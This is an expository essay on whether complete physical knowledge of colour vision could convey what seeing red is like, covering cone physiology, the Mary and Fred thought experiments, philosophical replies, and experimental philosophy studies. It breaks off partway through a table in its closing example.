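# Whether a complete physical description of colour vision could be conveyed to a person who has never seen colour

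## What would a complete physical description of colour vision contain?

Colour vision is the ability to tell lights and surfaces apart by the wavelengths they send to the eye as well as by their brightness. Physiologists can already describe much of it, from the pigments that absorb light to the nerve cells that carry signals into the brain. Since at least the 1920s, philosophers have asked whether even a complete description of this kind could let a person know what an experience is like without having had it. In the best-known version, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, Frank Jackson in 1982 imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has seen only black, white and grey. Whether Mary's knowledge leaves anything out depends a lot on how much "every physical fact" includes.

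### From light to the cortex

Visible light has wavelengths from about 380 to 780 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Two kinds of receptor in the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, turn this light into nerve signals. Rods work in dim light. They stop working under most daylight conditions, according to *Selecting, implementing and evaluating control and placebo conditions in light therapy*. Cones work in brighter light and come in three types, L, M and S, which are most sensitive to long, middle and short wavelengths. When a pigment molecule in a cone absorbs a photon, it changes shape and starts a chain of chemical reactions that produces an electrical signal.

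Stockman and Rider (2023), in *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities*, put the peaks of the three cone pigments at 551.9 nm (L), 529.8 nm (M) and 416.9 nm (S). Other tables give somewhat different numbers, such as the peaks of about 565, 535 and 445 nm in *Cone Photoreceptor Sensitivities and Unique Hue Chromatic Responses*, which are for cones in the living eye, where light first passes through a yellowish lens and a yellow pigment over the central retina. By Stockman and Rider's figures, the lens lets through only 1.7% of violet light at 400 nm. The sensitivity curves of L and M cones overlap across most of the spectrum, so nearly any light that excites one type also excites the other.

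"Individually, cone photoreceptors are colorblind", as Schmidt, Sabesan and colleagues (2018) write in *Sensations from a single M-cone depend on the activity of surrounding S-cones*. Wavelength affects how likely a cone is to absorb a photon, but every absorbed photon has the same effect on the cone, whatever its wavelength. Vision scientists call this the principle of univariance. It means that a weak light near the cone's peak sensitivity and a stronger light further from the peak can produce the same output. For example, according to the textbook chapter *Color Vision*, the L cone is 40% as sensitive per watt at 630 nm as at 570 nm, so 1 watt at 570 nm and 2.5 watts at 630 nm excite it equally.

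Information about wavelength comes from the ratio between the responses of different cone types. Doubling the intensity of a light doubles the number of photons each type absorbs, so the ratios stay the same, but changing the wavelength changes them. The standard measurements come from *The spectral sensitivities of the middle- and long-wavelength-sensitive cones* (Stockman and Sharpe, 2000), which isolated the M-cone curve by testing nine men who genetically lacked L cones, and the L-cone curve by testing twenty who genetically lacked M cones. With each type's peak sensitivity set to 1, the ratio of L to M response is about 0.97 for a green light at 545 nm, 1.6 for a yellow light at 580 nm and 6.8 for a red light at 630 nm.

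The retina begins comparing signals from the different cone types. Cones pass their signals to bipolar cells, and neighbouring horizontal cells feed back a signal that sets one cone's output against another's. Bipolar cells drive ganglion cells, whose fibres leave the eye as the optic nerve. *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the route from there. In the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station deep in the brain, L cones excite some cells and M cones suppress them, while other cells compare S-cone signals with the combined signals from L and M cones. Cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) compare the cone ratios in one patch of the scene with those next to it. The next area, V2, contains bands of cells that respond to particular hues, and cells in V4 probably help keep a surface's apparent colour steady when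 the lighting changes.

The current science of colour vision is far from complete. Researchers agree on the two early comparisons, L against M and S against L plus M, but *Pattern forming mechanisms of color vision* points out that there is no consensus on how or where the brain combines them into a hue. The wavelengths that people pick out as pure blue or pure yellow fit those two comparisons only roughly. Researchers had also not settled where in the retina S-cone signals join the red-green pathway. *Connectome of a human foveal retina*, which maps the connections in the patch with the sharpest vision, offers a new candidate. Mary, by stipulation, has the completed science, so gaps that more physiology would close do not support the view that she would still have something to learn.

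A complete description would also have to describe a particular person or a range of people. The ratio of L cones to M cones varies from about 1:1 in some people to roughly 17:1 in others, though Zhang and colleagues note that this scarcely affects colour vision. People also inherit different versions of the L pigment. Of the 304 men whose data Stockman and Sharpe pooled, 56% had one common version and the rest had another, with a slightly different sensitivity curve. Two people with normal colour vision can therefore disagree about whether two lights match.

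### Matching lights

The three cone types reduce any light, however complicated its spectrum, to three numbers. One can see how much this throws away by working out a match. Take a yellow light of a single wavelength, 580 nm, and give it a strength of 100 units, counted in photons. By Stockman and Sharpe's figures the L response is then 94.95 and the M response 61.05, and the S response is close to zero. Now try to get the same responses from *g* units of green light at 545 nm and *r* units of red light at 630 nm. The effects of two lights on a cone add up, so there is one equation for L and one for M:

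0.9579 *g* + 0.3613 *r* = 94.95

0.9917 *g* + 0.0534 *r* = 61.05

The solution is 55.3 units of green and 116.2 units of red. In whole numbers:

| Light | L | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units of yellow (580 nm) | 95 | 61 | 0 |
| 55.3 units of green (545 nm) | 53 | 55 | 0 |
| 116.2 units of red (630 nm) | 42 | 6 | 0 |
| Green and red together | 95 | 61 | 0 |

The S cones also pick up a little of the green, about 0.14 of a unit, which is small enough to ignore. The yellow light and the mixture have no wavelength in common, so a spectrometer would distinguish them immediately. They look identical to a person with average cones because every later stage of the visual system starts from the same three numbers. Vision scientists call two such lights metamers. A phone screen uses the same effect to show a yellow banana without emitting any yellow light.

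An observer who has only rods gets one number per light, so any two lights that the rods respond to can be matched by adjusting the intensity of one. HyperPhysics' *Luminous Efficacy Tables* list the sensitivity of the dark-adapted eye, which relies on rods, as 0.481 at 550 nm (green), 0.1212 at 580 nm (yellow) and 0.003335 at 630 nm (red), per unit of power. So 1 watt of the green light, about 4 watts of the yellow and about 144 watts of the red all have the same effect. To this observer, lights can differ only in brightness. Everyone sees this way on a dark night, when the cones no longer respond and the world looks grey.

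Three numbers per light also make it possible to draw a colour space, a map in which each colour is a point. The simplest one uses the L, M and S responses as coordinates. *Color Vision* places a light at 605 nm at 0.775, 0.265 and 0. Many points on this map correspond to no ordinary light. No natural light is at 1, 0, 0, for example, because a light that excites L cones always excites M cones to some extent. Schmidt, Boehm and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision*, got round this overlap by aiming light at single cones.

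Psychologists draw a different map, in which the distance between two colours represents how different they look. The hues form a circle on this map, with violet curving back towards red, although their wavelengths lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. *Spaces in the Brain* describes the receptor map as a cube and the psychological map as a double cone, and finds nothing in sensory physiology that corresponds to the colour circle. If a person without colour experience could work out anything about how colours look, the similarities and differences in the psychological map would be the natural place to start.

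### What counts as physical

That map belongs in a physical description in the broad sense of "physical" that most of the debate uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as physical the workings of receptors and neurons, the whole network of causes that links stimuli, brain processes and behaviour, and even the results of psychological experiments, provided that one can state them without words for how things feel. "The yellow light and the mixture look the same" might not meet that condition, but "Observers who turn the dials to 55.3 and 116.2 report no difference from the yellow light" does, as does a table of how often people confuse one sample with another. A physical description therefore contains everything about colour vision that one can state in the terms of physics, biology, function and behaviour, without words whose meaning depends on having had the experience.

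This definition is deliberately broad. Under it, Mary can know that people call tomatoes and blood by the same colour word, that they rate orange closer to red than to green, and exactly which neurons fire when they do so. The definition is also somewhat imprecise. Some philosophers want a tighter one, and the Encyclopedia cites Torin Alter's suggestion that physical knowledge is knowledge of structure, meaning whatever one can express in the vocabulary of logic, mathematics, laws of nature and perhaps space and time. Both versions define the physical by what people can express in certain vocabularies. A physicalist might answer that some physical facts cannot be expressed in those vocabularies, and defining physical *facts* this way would rule that answer out in advance. It is therefore safer to apply the definition only to descriptions and leave open whether such a description captures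 every physical fact.

The definition excludes any term for how red looks to the person looking at it. Philosophers say that there is something it is like to see red, meaning that the experience feels a certain way to the person having it. This felt quality is the experience's phenomenal character. Many writers call it a quale (plural qualia), and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the two terms as synonyms in current use. The word "qualia" was once associated with the theory that people perceive private mental objects called sense-data, but one can accept that experiences have a felt quality without accepting that theory.

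Physicalism is the view that everything is physical or, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism*, that everything supervenes on the physical. Experience supervenes on the physical if the physical facts completely fix it, so two worlds alike in every physical respect could not differ in what anybody feels. Physicalists can accept that red looks a certain way. They hold that the way it looks is either physical or fixed by the physical facts, just as the positions of the dots in a newspaper photograph fix whose face it shows.

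### Four people who have never seen colour

"A person who has never seen colour" could refer to several different kinds of people, and evidence about one kind does not necessarily apply to another.

Someone totally blind from birth has no visual experience, not even of grey. Philosophers before Jackson often used this case. Herbert Feigl asked in 1958 what a seeing person knows that a congenitally blind person could not, and in 1966 Paul Meehl imagined a blind scientist with complete knowledge of neurophysiology who still does not know "what red looks like". A blind person who fails to learn something from the physical description may be missing much more than colour, because the description would also have to convey what it is like to see at all.

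A person with achromatopsia, an inherited condition in which the cones do not work from birth, sees in shades of grey. Such a person relies on rods alone, whose signals vary only in strength. They already know what it is like to see shapes, shadows and brightness, so colour is much closer to being the only thing missing from their visual experience than it is for a blind person. However, the parts of their visual system that would compare cone signals have never received any.

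Mary's case is different because her cones work, and the light in a grey room excites all three types. They respond in much the same proportions wherever she looks, so the cells that compare their responses carry almost no signal. Only her surroundings keep her from seeing colour, and she would see it if she left the room. This assumes that a visual system brought up on greys develops normally, which the thought experiment takes for granted.

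The remaining person has two working cone types out of three and lacks only some colours. Stockman and Sharpe's subjects were protanopes, who have no working L cones, and deuteranopes, who have no working M cones. For a deuteranope, one of the two equations in the yellow match disappears, and 99 units of the green light alone, or 263 of the red alone, will match the 100 units of yellow. Lights that other people call green, yellow and red can therefore look the same to a deuteranope, who can still distinguish blues from yellows by comparing the responses of the S and L cones. *Keeping an eye on Parkinson's disease* puts the prevalence of inherited colour deficiency at 8% in males and 0.5% in females, mostly on the red-green axis, though those figures include milder forms in which all three cone types are present. Unlike the other three people, a person with two cone types knows what it is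 like to see *a* colour and may be able to use that to imagine others.

### Three separate questions

If one of these people learned the whole physical description, would that person then know what it is like to see red? The answer depends on what the person could work out or imagine, and it might differ between a blind person and one who has always seen blue and yellow.

If a complete physical description could not be conveyed to someone who has never seen colour, it would still be an open question whether the description left out a fact. People can fail to know something because they lack a skill, or because they know the fact under another description and do not recognise it. Physicalism is a claim about what exists, so ignorance alone does not refute it. A further argument is needed to get from "Mary does not know what red looks like" to "there is something non-physical about red experiences".

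An electrode, or a light aimed at chosen cells, might produce an experience of red in someone who had never had one. Whether this works depends on the state of that person's eyes and brain, and experiments can settle it. Even if it works, experiments alone cannot settle whether the person has learned what red is like from the description or has merely had the experience that the description was meant to replace.

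## What is the argument from Mary, the colour scientist?

Several philosophers before Jackson argued that complete physical knowledge would leave out how an experience feels. In an early example cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C. D. Broad imagined in 1925 an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who could also perceive the structure of atoms. The archangel could work out the exact structure of an ammonia molecule and predict how the gas would change the lining of a human nose and the nerves behind it. Broad thought the archangel could not predict that ammonia would smell the way it does, or even that it would have a smell, unless he had smelled it himself or somebody had told him.

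Herbert Feigl's 1958 discussion of the congenitally blind also included a Martian who can predict everything people do and say at an armistice commemoration but lacks the compassion and piety they feel. Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that a person could know every objective fact about a bat's sonar and still not know what it is like for the bat to perceive with it. He concluded that nobody yet understands how physicalism could be true, not that it is false. Howard Robinson's deaf scientist, who knows everything about the physical processes of hearing, appeared in 1982, the same year as Mary.

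A physicalist can reply to Broad that the archangel *would* know how ammonia smells, which leaves both sides with little more to say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* credits the Mary example with breaking this deadlock. Mary eventually sees red, so a physicalist who thinks she already knew what it looks like has to explain why she seems to learn something. Broad could have got the same effect by having the archangel later smell ammonia, so Jackson improved the presentation of the idea more than the idea itself. The Mary example also avoids a distraction in Nagel's. Bats are so unlike people that our failure to imagine their experience might only show the limits of human imagination, which would not count against physicalism.

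### Fred and Mary

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) called himself a "qualia freak". He thought it obvious that no physical description could capture the smell of a rose, and he thought this alone refuted physicalism. He accepted that many people did not find it obvious, so he looked for premises that nearly everyone would grant.

Jackson's first example was Fred, who sees a colour that nobody else sees. Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups, and if someone shuffles them out of his sight, he sorts them into the same groups again. He says the tomatoes come in two colours, which he calls red₁ and red₂, and which look as different to him as yellow and blue. Physiologists find that his visual system separates two bands of wavelengths at the red end of the spectrum, perhaps because he has an extra type of cone. With a fourth type of cone, Fred would have four cone responses to each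 light instead of the usual three, so some lights that look the same to other people would look different to him.

Researchers could establish all of this and still want to know what the extra colour looks like. Jackson then supposes that Fred leaves his body to science and that surgeons transplant his visual system into someone else. People would be excited, because somebody would at last find out what Fred had been trying to tell them. The researchers already had all the physical information about Fred, so Jackson argues that if there was still something to find out, the physical information was not all the information.

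Jackson used Mary to make the same point about familiar colours. She studies the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television, and specialises in the neurophysiology of vision. She acquires all the physical information about seeing colour, including which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina and how this leads, through the nervous system, vocal cords and lungs, to somebody saying "The sky is blue". Then she leaves the room, or someone gives her a colour television. Jackson found it obvious that she would learn something about the world and about people's visual experience of it. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that physicalism is false.

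Readers of Mary's story already know what red looks like and have to imagine not knowing it, which is hard to do reliably. Readers of Fred's story don't have to imagine their ignorance, because none of them knows what red₁ and red₂ look like. But they also lack complete physical information about Fred, and their ignorance might disappear if they had it.

### What Jackson clarified in 1986

In *What Mary Didn't Know*, Jackson (1986) restated the argument in reply to the philosopher Paul Churchland. He stressed that physicalism allows no exceptions, so a physicalist must hold that anyone who knows everything physical knows everything.

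Jackson also clarified that Mary would not know what seeing red is like, whatever she could imagine, so the argument does not depend on her being unable to imagine red. If physicalism were true, he argued, she would already have the information and would not need to imagine anything. This seems to me the right reading of "know", because Mary might happen to picture red correctly and have no idea that she had done so.

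Mary's problem is also not a failure to draw conclusions. People often know two things without putting them together, but Jackson thought that Mary, on leaving the room, would not say she could have worked out what it is like to see colour by making a few more inferences.

The last clarification is that the difficulty for physicalism comes from what Mary learns about other people's experiences. Their experiences of tomatoes had a certain feature all along, and Mary did not know about it even though she knew everything physical about those people. A physicalist can accept that she also learns new facts about her own experiences of red, because those facts did not exist until she saw red and her brain changed.

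Jackson had drawn a related distinction in 1982 between his argument and Nagel's. Fred knows that he himself is seeing red₁, and nobody else can know this in the same way, because nobody else is Fred. Physicalists and their opponents can agree on that. Jackson was asking about a property of Fred's experience that other people could in principle learn about without becoming Fred.

One of Churchland's objections was that the argument proves too much. Suppose a dualist, who thinks that qualia are not physical, lectures Mary about them over the black-and-white television. She would still seem to learn something on leaving the room, so the argument would refute dualism as well. Jackson replied that such lectures could teach her some things, such as that the qualia people have for yellow and blue differ nearly as much as those for black and white, but that there is no reason to think they would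 teach her everything about qualia, whereas lectures could plausibly cover everything physical.

This is a reasonable defence of the argument against physicalism, but it involves a large concession about descriptions. If the dualist's lectures also fail to convey colour, then the restriction to physical terms is not the only reason descriptions fail.

Jackson admitted in 1986 that he could not prove his premises, but called them highly plausible. He eventually gave up the argument, and wrote in *Postscript on Qualia* that the redness of our reds can in principle be deduced from the physical nature of the world.

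### From missing knowledge to a missing fact

Jackson's 1982 version uses the word "information", which can mean either what somebody knows or the facts that they know about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Terence Horgan, distinguishes two arguments, one for each meaning.

| | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | Before leaving the room, Mary has complete physical knowledge about human colour vision. | Before leaving the room, Mary knows every physical fact about human colour vision. |
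| Second premise | She lacks some factual knowledge about human colour vision. | There is some fact about human colour vision that she does not know. |
| Conclusion | Some knowledge about colour vision is not physical knowledge. | Some facts about colour vision are not physical facts. |

A physicalist can accept the weak conclusion, which concerns only kinds of knowledge. Jackson clearly wanted the strong conclusion, which contradicts physicalism.

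The weak form does not entail the strong one. Suppose that John is in Amsterdam but thinks he is in Venice, and that he has also forgotten that he is John. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam, perhaps from a newspaper. When he realises "I am in Amsterdam", he learns something that can change how he acts. Yet many philosophers would say that he has come to know an old fact in a new way, because what makes his new belief true is John's being in Amsterdam, which he knew already.

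The example shows that a person can gain factual knowledge even when no fact was previously unknown to them. It does not establish that Mary is in John's position, because John's ignorance is about himself, and Jackson had set that kind of ignorance aside when he discussed Fred.

The main replies reject different steps of the argument. A few philosophers, such as Owen Flanagan, grant that Mary has complete physical knowledge but deny that she therefore knows every physical fact, because some of those facts cannot be expressed in scientific language. Daniel Dennett rejects the second premise of the weak version, because he thinks Mary would have worked out what red looks like before she saw it.

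David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow reject the same premise because they think Mary gains abilities, such as imagining and recognising red, but learns no new truth. Earl Conee agrees that she learns no new truth but thinks she gains acquaintance with red rather than abilities. Physicalists most often reply by accepting both weak premises and denying that missing knowledge implies a missing fact, because they think Mary, like John, comes to know an old fact in a new way. Anyone who accepts both strong premises has to accept the strong conclusion.

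### Marianna and the colour of the sky

When Mary sees her first ripe tomato, she has an experience of red and, at the same time, learns that this is the experience other people have when they look at tomatoes. Nida-Rümelin (1995) separated these two events in *What Mary Couldn't Know*, using a character called Marianna.

Marianna has also spent her life in a black-and-white house. For an experiment, psychologists redecorate it with walls and tables of every colour, but they do not tell her the colours' names. They also keep her from seeing anything whose colour she has heard about, such as leaves, tomatoes or the sky. Then they show her a blue, a red, a green and a yellow slide, and ask which one shows the colour that people with normal vision see when they look at the sky. Marianna has heard how beautiful the summer sky is, and she finds the red slide especially beautiful, so she points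 to that one.

It is hard to say what Marianna now believes about the sky. If asked, she would say that it looks blue to most people, and by "blue" she would mean what the rest of her community means. But when she imagines what those people see, she imagines a red sky. Nida-Rümelin says that Marianna has the *nonphenomenal* belief that the sky looks blue to others and the *phenomenal* belief that it looks red to them. A phenomenal belief involves a phenomenal concept, a way of thinking about a kind of experience that, on the usual view, a person can gain only by having that experience.

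In ordinary life the two kinds of belief go together, so nobody needs to distinguish them. But there may be real exceptions. Nida-Rümelin cites a genetic hypothesis that some people have an unusual arrangement of pigments in their cones, which makes things that look greenish to others look reddish to them. These people would have learned the word "green" from grass and leaves like everyone else, and would use it for the same objects.

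Marianna therefore makes progress twice. In the redecorated house she gets new concepts, which let her ask for the first time which of *these* colours is the colour of the sky. She gets the answer when she goes outside. Nida-Rümelin takes the knowledge argument to be about the answer, since the answer concerns other people's experience. Robert Stalnaker thinks the puzzling part comes earlier, when she first sees the colours. Sassarini (2025), in *Is the Knowledge Argument a Frege Puzzle?*, divides Mary's own story in the same way. Mary first sees a red object without knowing that it is red and invents the word "wow" for how it looks. Somebody tells her only later that this was an experience of red.

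Stalnaker's choice seems better for Mary, because she knows far more than Marianna needs to. Mary could point a spectrometer at the red slide, find that its light is mostly long-wavelength, and recall that people call such light red. She could also check that her own cones and brain respond as other people's do. Physical knowledge she already had, plus a few measurements, would therefore let her connect the new experience to the word "red", but would not give her the experience itself.

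This raises some difficulty for the strong form of the argument. When Mary first sees the slide, she has an experience and forms a concept of it, but it is not clear that she learns any truth. When she later learns a truth about other people, she relies heavily on the physical description. A defender of the argument can reply that, in the room, she could not even have considered the truth she later learns, that tomatoes look like *this* to other people. As in John's case, the question is whether that makes it a new fact or an old one in a new form.

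### What non-philosophers say

Jackson's argument relies on most people agreeing that Mary would not know what red is like. Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022), in *Who knows what Mary knew?*, presented a version of the story to members of the general US population. Of those who answered, 82.1% said that Mary does not know what it is like to see red before she sees it. This was significantly above chance and held across demographic groups, so the judgement is not limited to people with philosophical training.

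Agreeing that Mary does not know what red is like supports only part of the argument. Lewis could agree and say she lacks a skill, and Conee could agree and say she lacks acquaintance with the colour. Agreement therefore leaves open whether there is a fact she does not know.

We also can't infer that most people share philosophers' idea of phenomenal character. In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) combined earlier evidence with a new cross-cultural study to argue that this concept is not widespread. In *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, Wyrwa (2022) has serious doubts about whether such experiments measure what they are meant to. Either way, someone can think that Mary is missing something without having any theory of what it is.

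### Why people find the case persuasive

The psychologist Iris Berent proposes that Mary's first sight of red strikes people as a deep change because it seems physical. People tend to think of knowledge as separate from the body and of seeing as something the eyes do. They also tend to think that a change is deep when it affects a person's essence, which they locate inside the body. Berent's proposal is nearly the reverse of an explanation she associates with the philosopher David Chalmers, that people find the experience significant because they recognise that it is not physical.

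Berent (2023), in *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology*, tested this on adult native English speakers recruited online. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how "transformative" a new experience was and how likely it was to show up in a brain scan. The first experiment compared Mary seeing a red rose with Jack, an expert billiards player, taking a crash course in the physics behind his shots. The second compared Mary with Susan, a painter of roses who learns the science of colour. The third used only Mary and varied whether she saw the rose consciously or it was flashed too briefly for her to notice. The fourth repeated the third with more participants.

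| Mary consciously seeing the rose, compared with | People analysed | Difference in "transformative" ratings (*d*) | Correlation between Mary's "transformative" and brain-scan ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack learning physics | 25 | 1.21 | 0.36 |
| Susan learning colour science | 57 | 2.17 | 0.48 |
| Mary shown the rose too briefly to notice | 29 | 1.05 | 0.51 |
| The same, repeated | 56 | 1.24 | 0.63 |

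Here *d* is the difference between the average ratings relative to their spread, and all four differences are large. People also rated Mary's conscious sight of the rose as more likely to show up in her brain than the knowledge she had before seeing it or the flash she did not notice. Those who found the experience more transformative tended to think it more likely to appear on the scan, although this correlation was not quite statistically significant in the first experiment (*p* = 0.08).

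Participants in the fourth experiment also judged which psychological traits would carry over to a replica of someone's body and which would survive in an afterlife. They thought traits to do with knowledge were less likely than others to appear in the replica and more likely to survive death. Those who expected the other traits to appear in the replica also tended to find Mary's experience more transformative, but the correlation was 0.32, so one rating accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. The 28 people in a fifth experiment also considered Mary's experience transformative, but not a matching experience in an AI system.

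These results are good evidence that people do not see Mary's new experience as cut off from her brain. They are weaker evidence against the knowledge argument. The participants rated how transformative the experience was, but Jackson's premise is only that Mary learns something, and a person could accept that while thinking the discovery minor. A dualist would also expect the brain scan to change. In 1982 Jackson thought that brain events cause qualia, so on his view a new quale comes with a new brain event. Berent acknowledges that the prediction about brain scans rests on assumptions beyond what Chalmers wrote.

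A reviewer also worried that seeing colour for the first time is just a bigger or more emotional change than taking a course. Berent correctly answered that the third and fourth experiments did not involve a course. But seeing a rose is also a bigger change for Mary than not noticing one, so the worry does not entirely go away. Berent also acknowledges that the experiments did not establish that either bias *causes* the reaction to Mary.

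Even if Berent is right about the cause of these intuitions, the experiments cannot settle whether consciousness is physical, as the 2023 paper states. Berent (2024), in *Consciousness isn't "hard"*, goes further and concludes that intuitions with this origin "cannot be trusted to reflect what consciousness is", partly because people treat consciousness as physical in Mary's case and as separable from the body in others, such as when they imagine a person's physical duplicate that has no experiences. But these judgements are compatible, because someone can believe that every experience shows up in the brain and also that a brain could exist without experience in some other possible world.

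The better argument is that a bias might produce the same reaction to Mary whether or not she had anything to learn. If so, the reaction would be no evidence either way about whether she learns something. The biases Berent describes would explain why seeing red feels momentous, which is not quite the same as explaining why 82% of people think that Mary did not know what seeing red was like. To show that this judgement is mistaken, a critic would have to explain how Mary could work out what red looks like from the physical description.

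## Could she work out what red looks like from the description?

A conclusion is deducible if someone can reach it by reasoning alone from what they already know. In the thought experiment, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision, and in Torin Alter's version she also reasons perfectly. If what red looks like were deducible from those facts, she would know it before she left the room. Several philosophers think she would already know what red looks like by then.

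### The blue banana

In 1991 Daniel Dennett gave the story a different ending. Mary's captors decide to let her see colour, and as a trick they start with a bright blue banana. She tells them at once that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. Her explanation of how she knew has four steps:

1. Before seeing any colour, she wrote down exactly what a yellow object and a blue object would each do to her nervous system.
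2. These effects include her own reactions, so she knew which thoughts each colour would give her.
3. When the banana appeared, she noticed that her reactions were the ones she had listed for blue.
4. She knew that people call bananas yellow, so she concluded that her captors were trying to fool her.

Dennett argued that the usual ending doesn't prove Mary learns something, because readers imagine a Mary who knows a great deal, while in the story she knows everything physical. He did not claim that his alternative ending proves she learns nothing. He also argued that many people will grant that Mary could tell a colour is *not* yellow by checking for a reaction that only yellow causes. Since she knows all the reactions to all the colours, it is hard to say where her progress would stop.

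The third step is the difficult one. In a version described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary reads the answer off a brain scanner. Without a scanner, she has to recognise her brain's responses by what it is like to have them, but her notes describe them in physiological terms. Some reactions, such as a quicker pulse or an urge to look again, might connect the experience to the description. Suppose these are enough for her to name any colour she sees.

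She would still name the colour only after seeing it, just as a detective with a suspect's fingerprints can identify him at their first meeting without having known his face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar reply. If Mary sees red and correctly concludes that this is what people call red, she gains a new concept and new beliefs that use it, such as that roses look like *this*. Her earlier knowledge was therefore incomplete, even if she completed it quickly.

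Dennett would answer that nothing was missing. In his view, the way blue looks to someone is just the sum of that person's innate and learned reactions to it, so a full list of those reactions already describes how blue looks. If he is right, Mary does know what blue looks like. But this conclusion depends entirely on his view that looks are reactions, and the banana story gives readers who doubt that view no reason to accept it.

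Dennett takes his example of a successful description from music. Nobody today can hear a Bach cantata quite as a churchgoer in Leipzig heard it in 1725, because its hymn tunes had associations for that congregation that they don't have for us. We can still understand roughly what it was like by thinking of a new setting of a familiar carol. This works, but we already know how tunes sound and how it feels to recognise one. And if associations were all that made experiences hard to describe, a first sight of red should be among the easiest to describe, because it has hardly any.

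### Imagining a brain state

Paul Churchland also thought that complete knowledge would let Mary work out how colours look. He suggested that a neuroscientist who knew exactly which pattern of brain activity occurs when people see red could learn to imagine being in that state from its neural description. Musicians do something comparable when they read an unfamiliar chord in a score and hear it in their heads.

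However, the musician has already heard the notes that make up the chord, while Mary has no colours to combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a more general objection. Churchland's argument requires that complete physical knowledge *guarantee* the ability to imagine blue, but most people assume that a person can acquire physical knowledge whatever senses they have. Someone born without a working visual system could learn the same neuroscience and presumably still be unable to picture blue. If two people know the same facts but only one can picture blue, the ability depends on something besides those facts.

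Mary might succeed all the same. She could watch her brain on a scanner and try one mental exercise after another until her visual cortex entered the right state. She would then know what red looks like without leaving the room, and the description would have told her when to stop. But she would have found out by having the experience, or something very close to it, and not by deducing anything. (Dennett later invented a robot, RoboMary, that puts itself into the right state deliberately. Amy Kind argues that Mary could imagine red in her room without any such effort, which matters more to whether she later gains a skill.)

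### Whether the description is too short

Perhaps descriptions fall short simply because words carry much less information than experiences contain. Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. They treat the richness of an experience as the amount of information in it, and its ineffability as the amount that goes missing between the experience and the report. For an experience *S* and a message *M*, the loss is

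*H*(*S*|*M*) = *H*(*S*) − *I*(*S*;*M*)

where *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the experience before anyone hears the message, and *I*(*S*;*M*) is the part of that uncertainty that the message removes. Suppose that somebody sees one of eight equally likely shades, and that people call four of them "red" and the other four "orange". It takes 3 bits to pick out one shade from eight. The word "red" halves the possibilities, which removes 1 bit, so 2 bits are lost.

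In the model, much of the information loss happens before anyone speaks. Brain activity passes through many brief states and then settles into one of a smaller number of stable patterns, called attractors. Several paths lead to the same attractor, so the path cannot be identified from the attractor alone. Speech and long-term memory receive only the attractor, and speech compresses it further, since a sentence of *n* characters from a set of 256 carries at most 8*n* bits. Even if experiences were entirely physical, they would therefore seem to contain more than people can say about them.

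This plausibly explains why people struggle to describe a sunset, but it does not explain much about Mary. Her description can be as long as it needs to be, and seeing a plain red patch is not a particularly rich experience. Ji and colleagues themselves use a colour code that specifies any shade in 24 bits. Mary's description can include those 24 bits and the activity of every neuron.

Ji and colleagues' second explanation for cases like Mary's is that the listener's brain differs from the speaker's. They measure the difference by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce a specification of the speaker's brain from a specification of the listener's. They prove an upper limit on how much the listener misses, which rises with the length of this program. Mary has memorised how other people's brains respond to red, but this does not give her a brain that responds the same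 way.

Knowing how a brain responds is different from having a brain that responds that way. But the theorem only gives an upper limit on how much is lost, so a big difference between two brains does not prove that much is lost. Mary's notes contain a complete specification of the speaker's brain. If those notes count as part of what she has, the program can be very short, and by this measure she misses almost nothing. The model treats an experience as a list of numbers, which Mary could calculate. If she still would not know what red looks like, the reason is not that she lacks information in this sense.

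### The missing shade of blue

The facts about which colours look alike are the part of Mary's description that comes closest to how colours look. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that every simple idea is a copy of some earlier sensory experience, but he offered an exception that relies on such similarities. He imagined a man who has seen every colour except one shade of blue. When all the other blues are laid out in front of him from deepest to lightest, the man notices that two neighbouring shades differ more than the others do. Hume thought the man could then imagine the missing shade.

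Hume considered this case too unusual to justify changing his general rule. Later readers have pointed out that it is not unusual at all, because if the man can supply a missing blue, he can presumably supply a missing green or a missing musical note. The exception is still limited in another way, because the man finds the new shade *between* shades he knows.

In a colour space, the shade halfway between two others is at the average of their positions. The average of two greys is also a grey, so Hume's method could give Mary any grey she had missed, but no red. It also would not give red to someone who had seen only blues, yellows and greys, since the averages of those colours are all blues, yellows or greys.

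In *A thought experiment*, Dennett blames Hume's difficulty on the assumption that colours are simple, and says that colour experience is highly complex and made up of parts. Mary might then be able to assemble red from parts she already has, but not if one of them is how reddish a thing looks. If the parts are expectations and tendencies to react, as Dennett thinks, she can know about all of them, but this again assumes that the look of a colour is nothing more than people's reactions to it.

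### Matching colours to names

Relations between colours are much more useful to someone who has already seen some colours but does not know their names, like Marianna in her redecorated house. If she sees three patches, X, Y and Z, and knows that they are red, orange and blue in some order, she can match the names to the patches in six ways. If the three colours were all equally different from one another, all six matchings would fit what she knows about their similarities, and she could only guess.

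Now suppose instead that, according to her books, red and orange are 1 unit apart, red and blue 2 units, and orange and blue 2.5 units. She looks at the patches and judges that X and Y are 1 unit apart, X and Z 2 units, and Y and Z 2.5 units. She can then test each matching:

| Red, orange, blue | Red to orange (should be 1) | Red to blue (should be 2) | Orange to blue (should be 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
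| X, Y, Z | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
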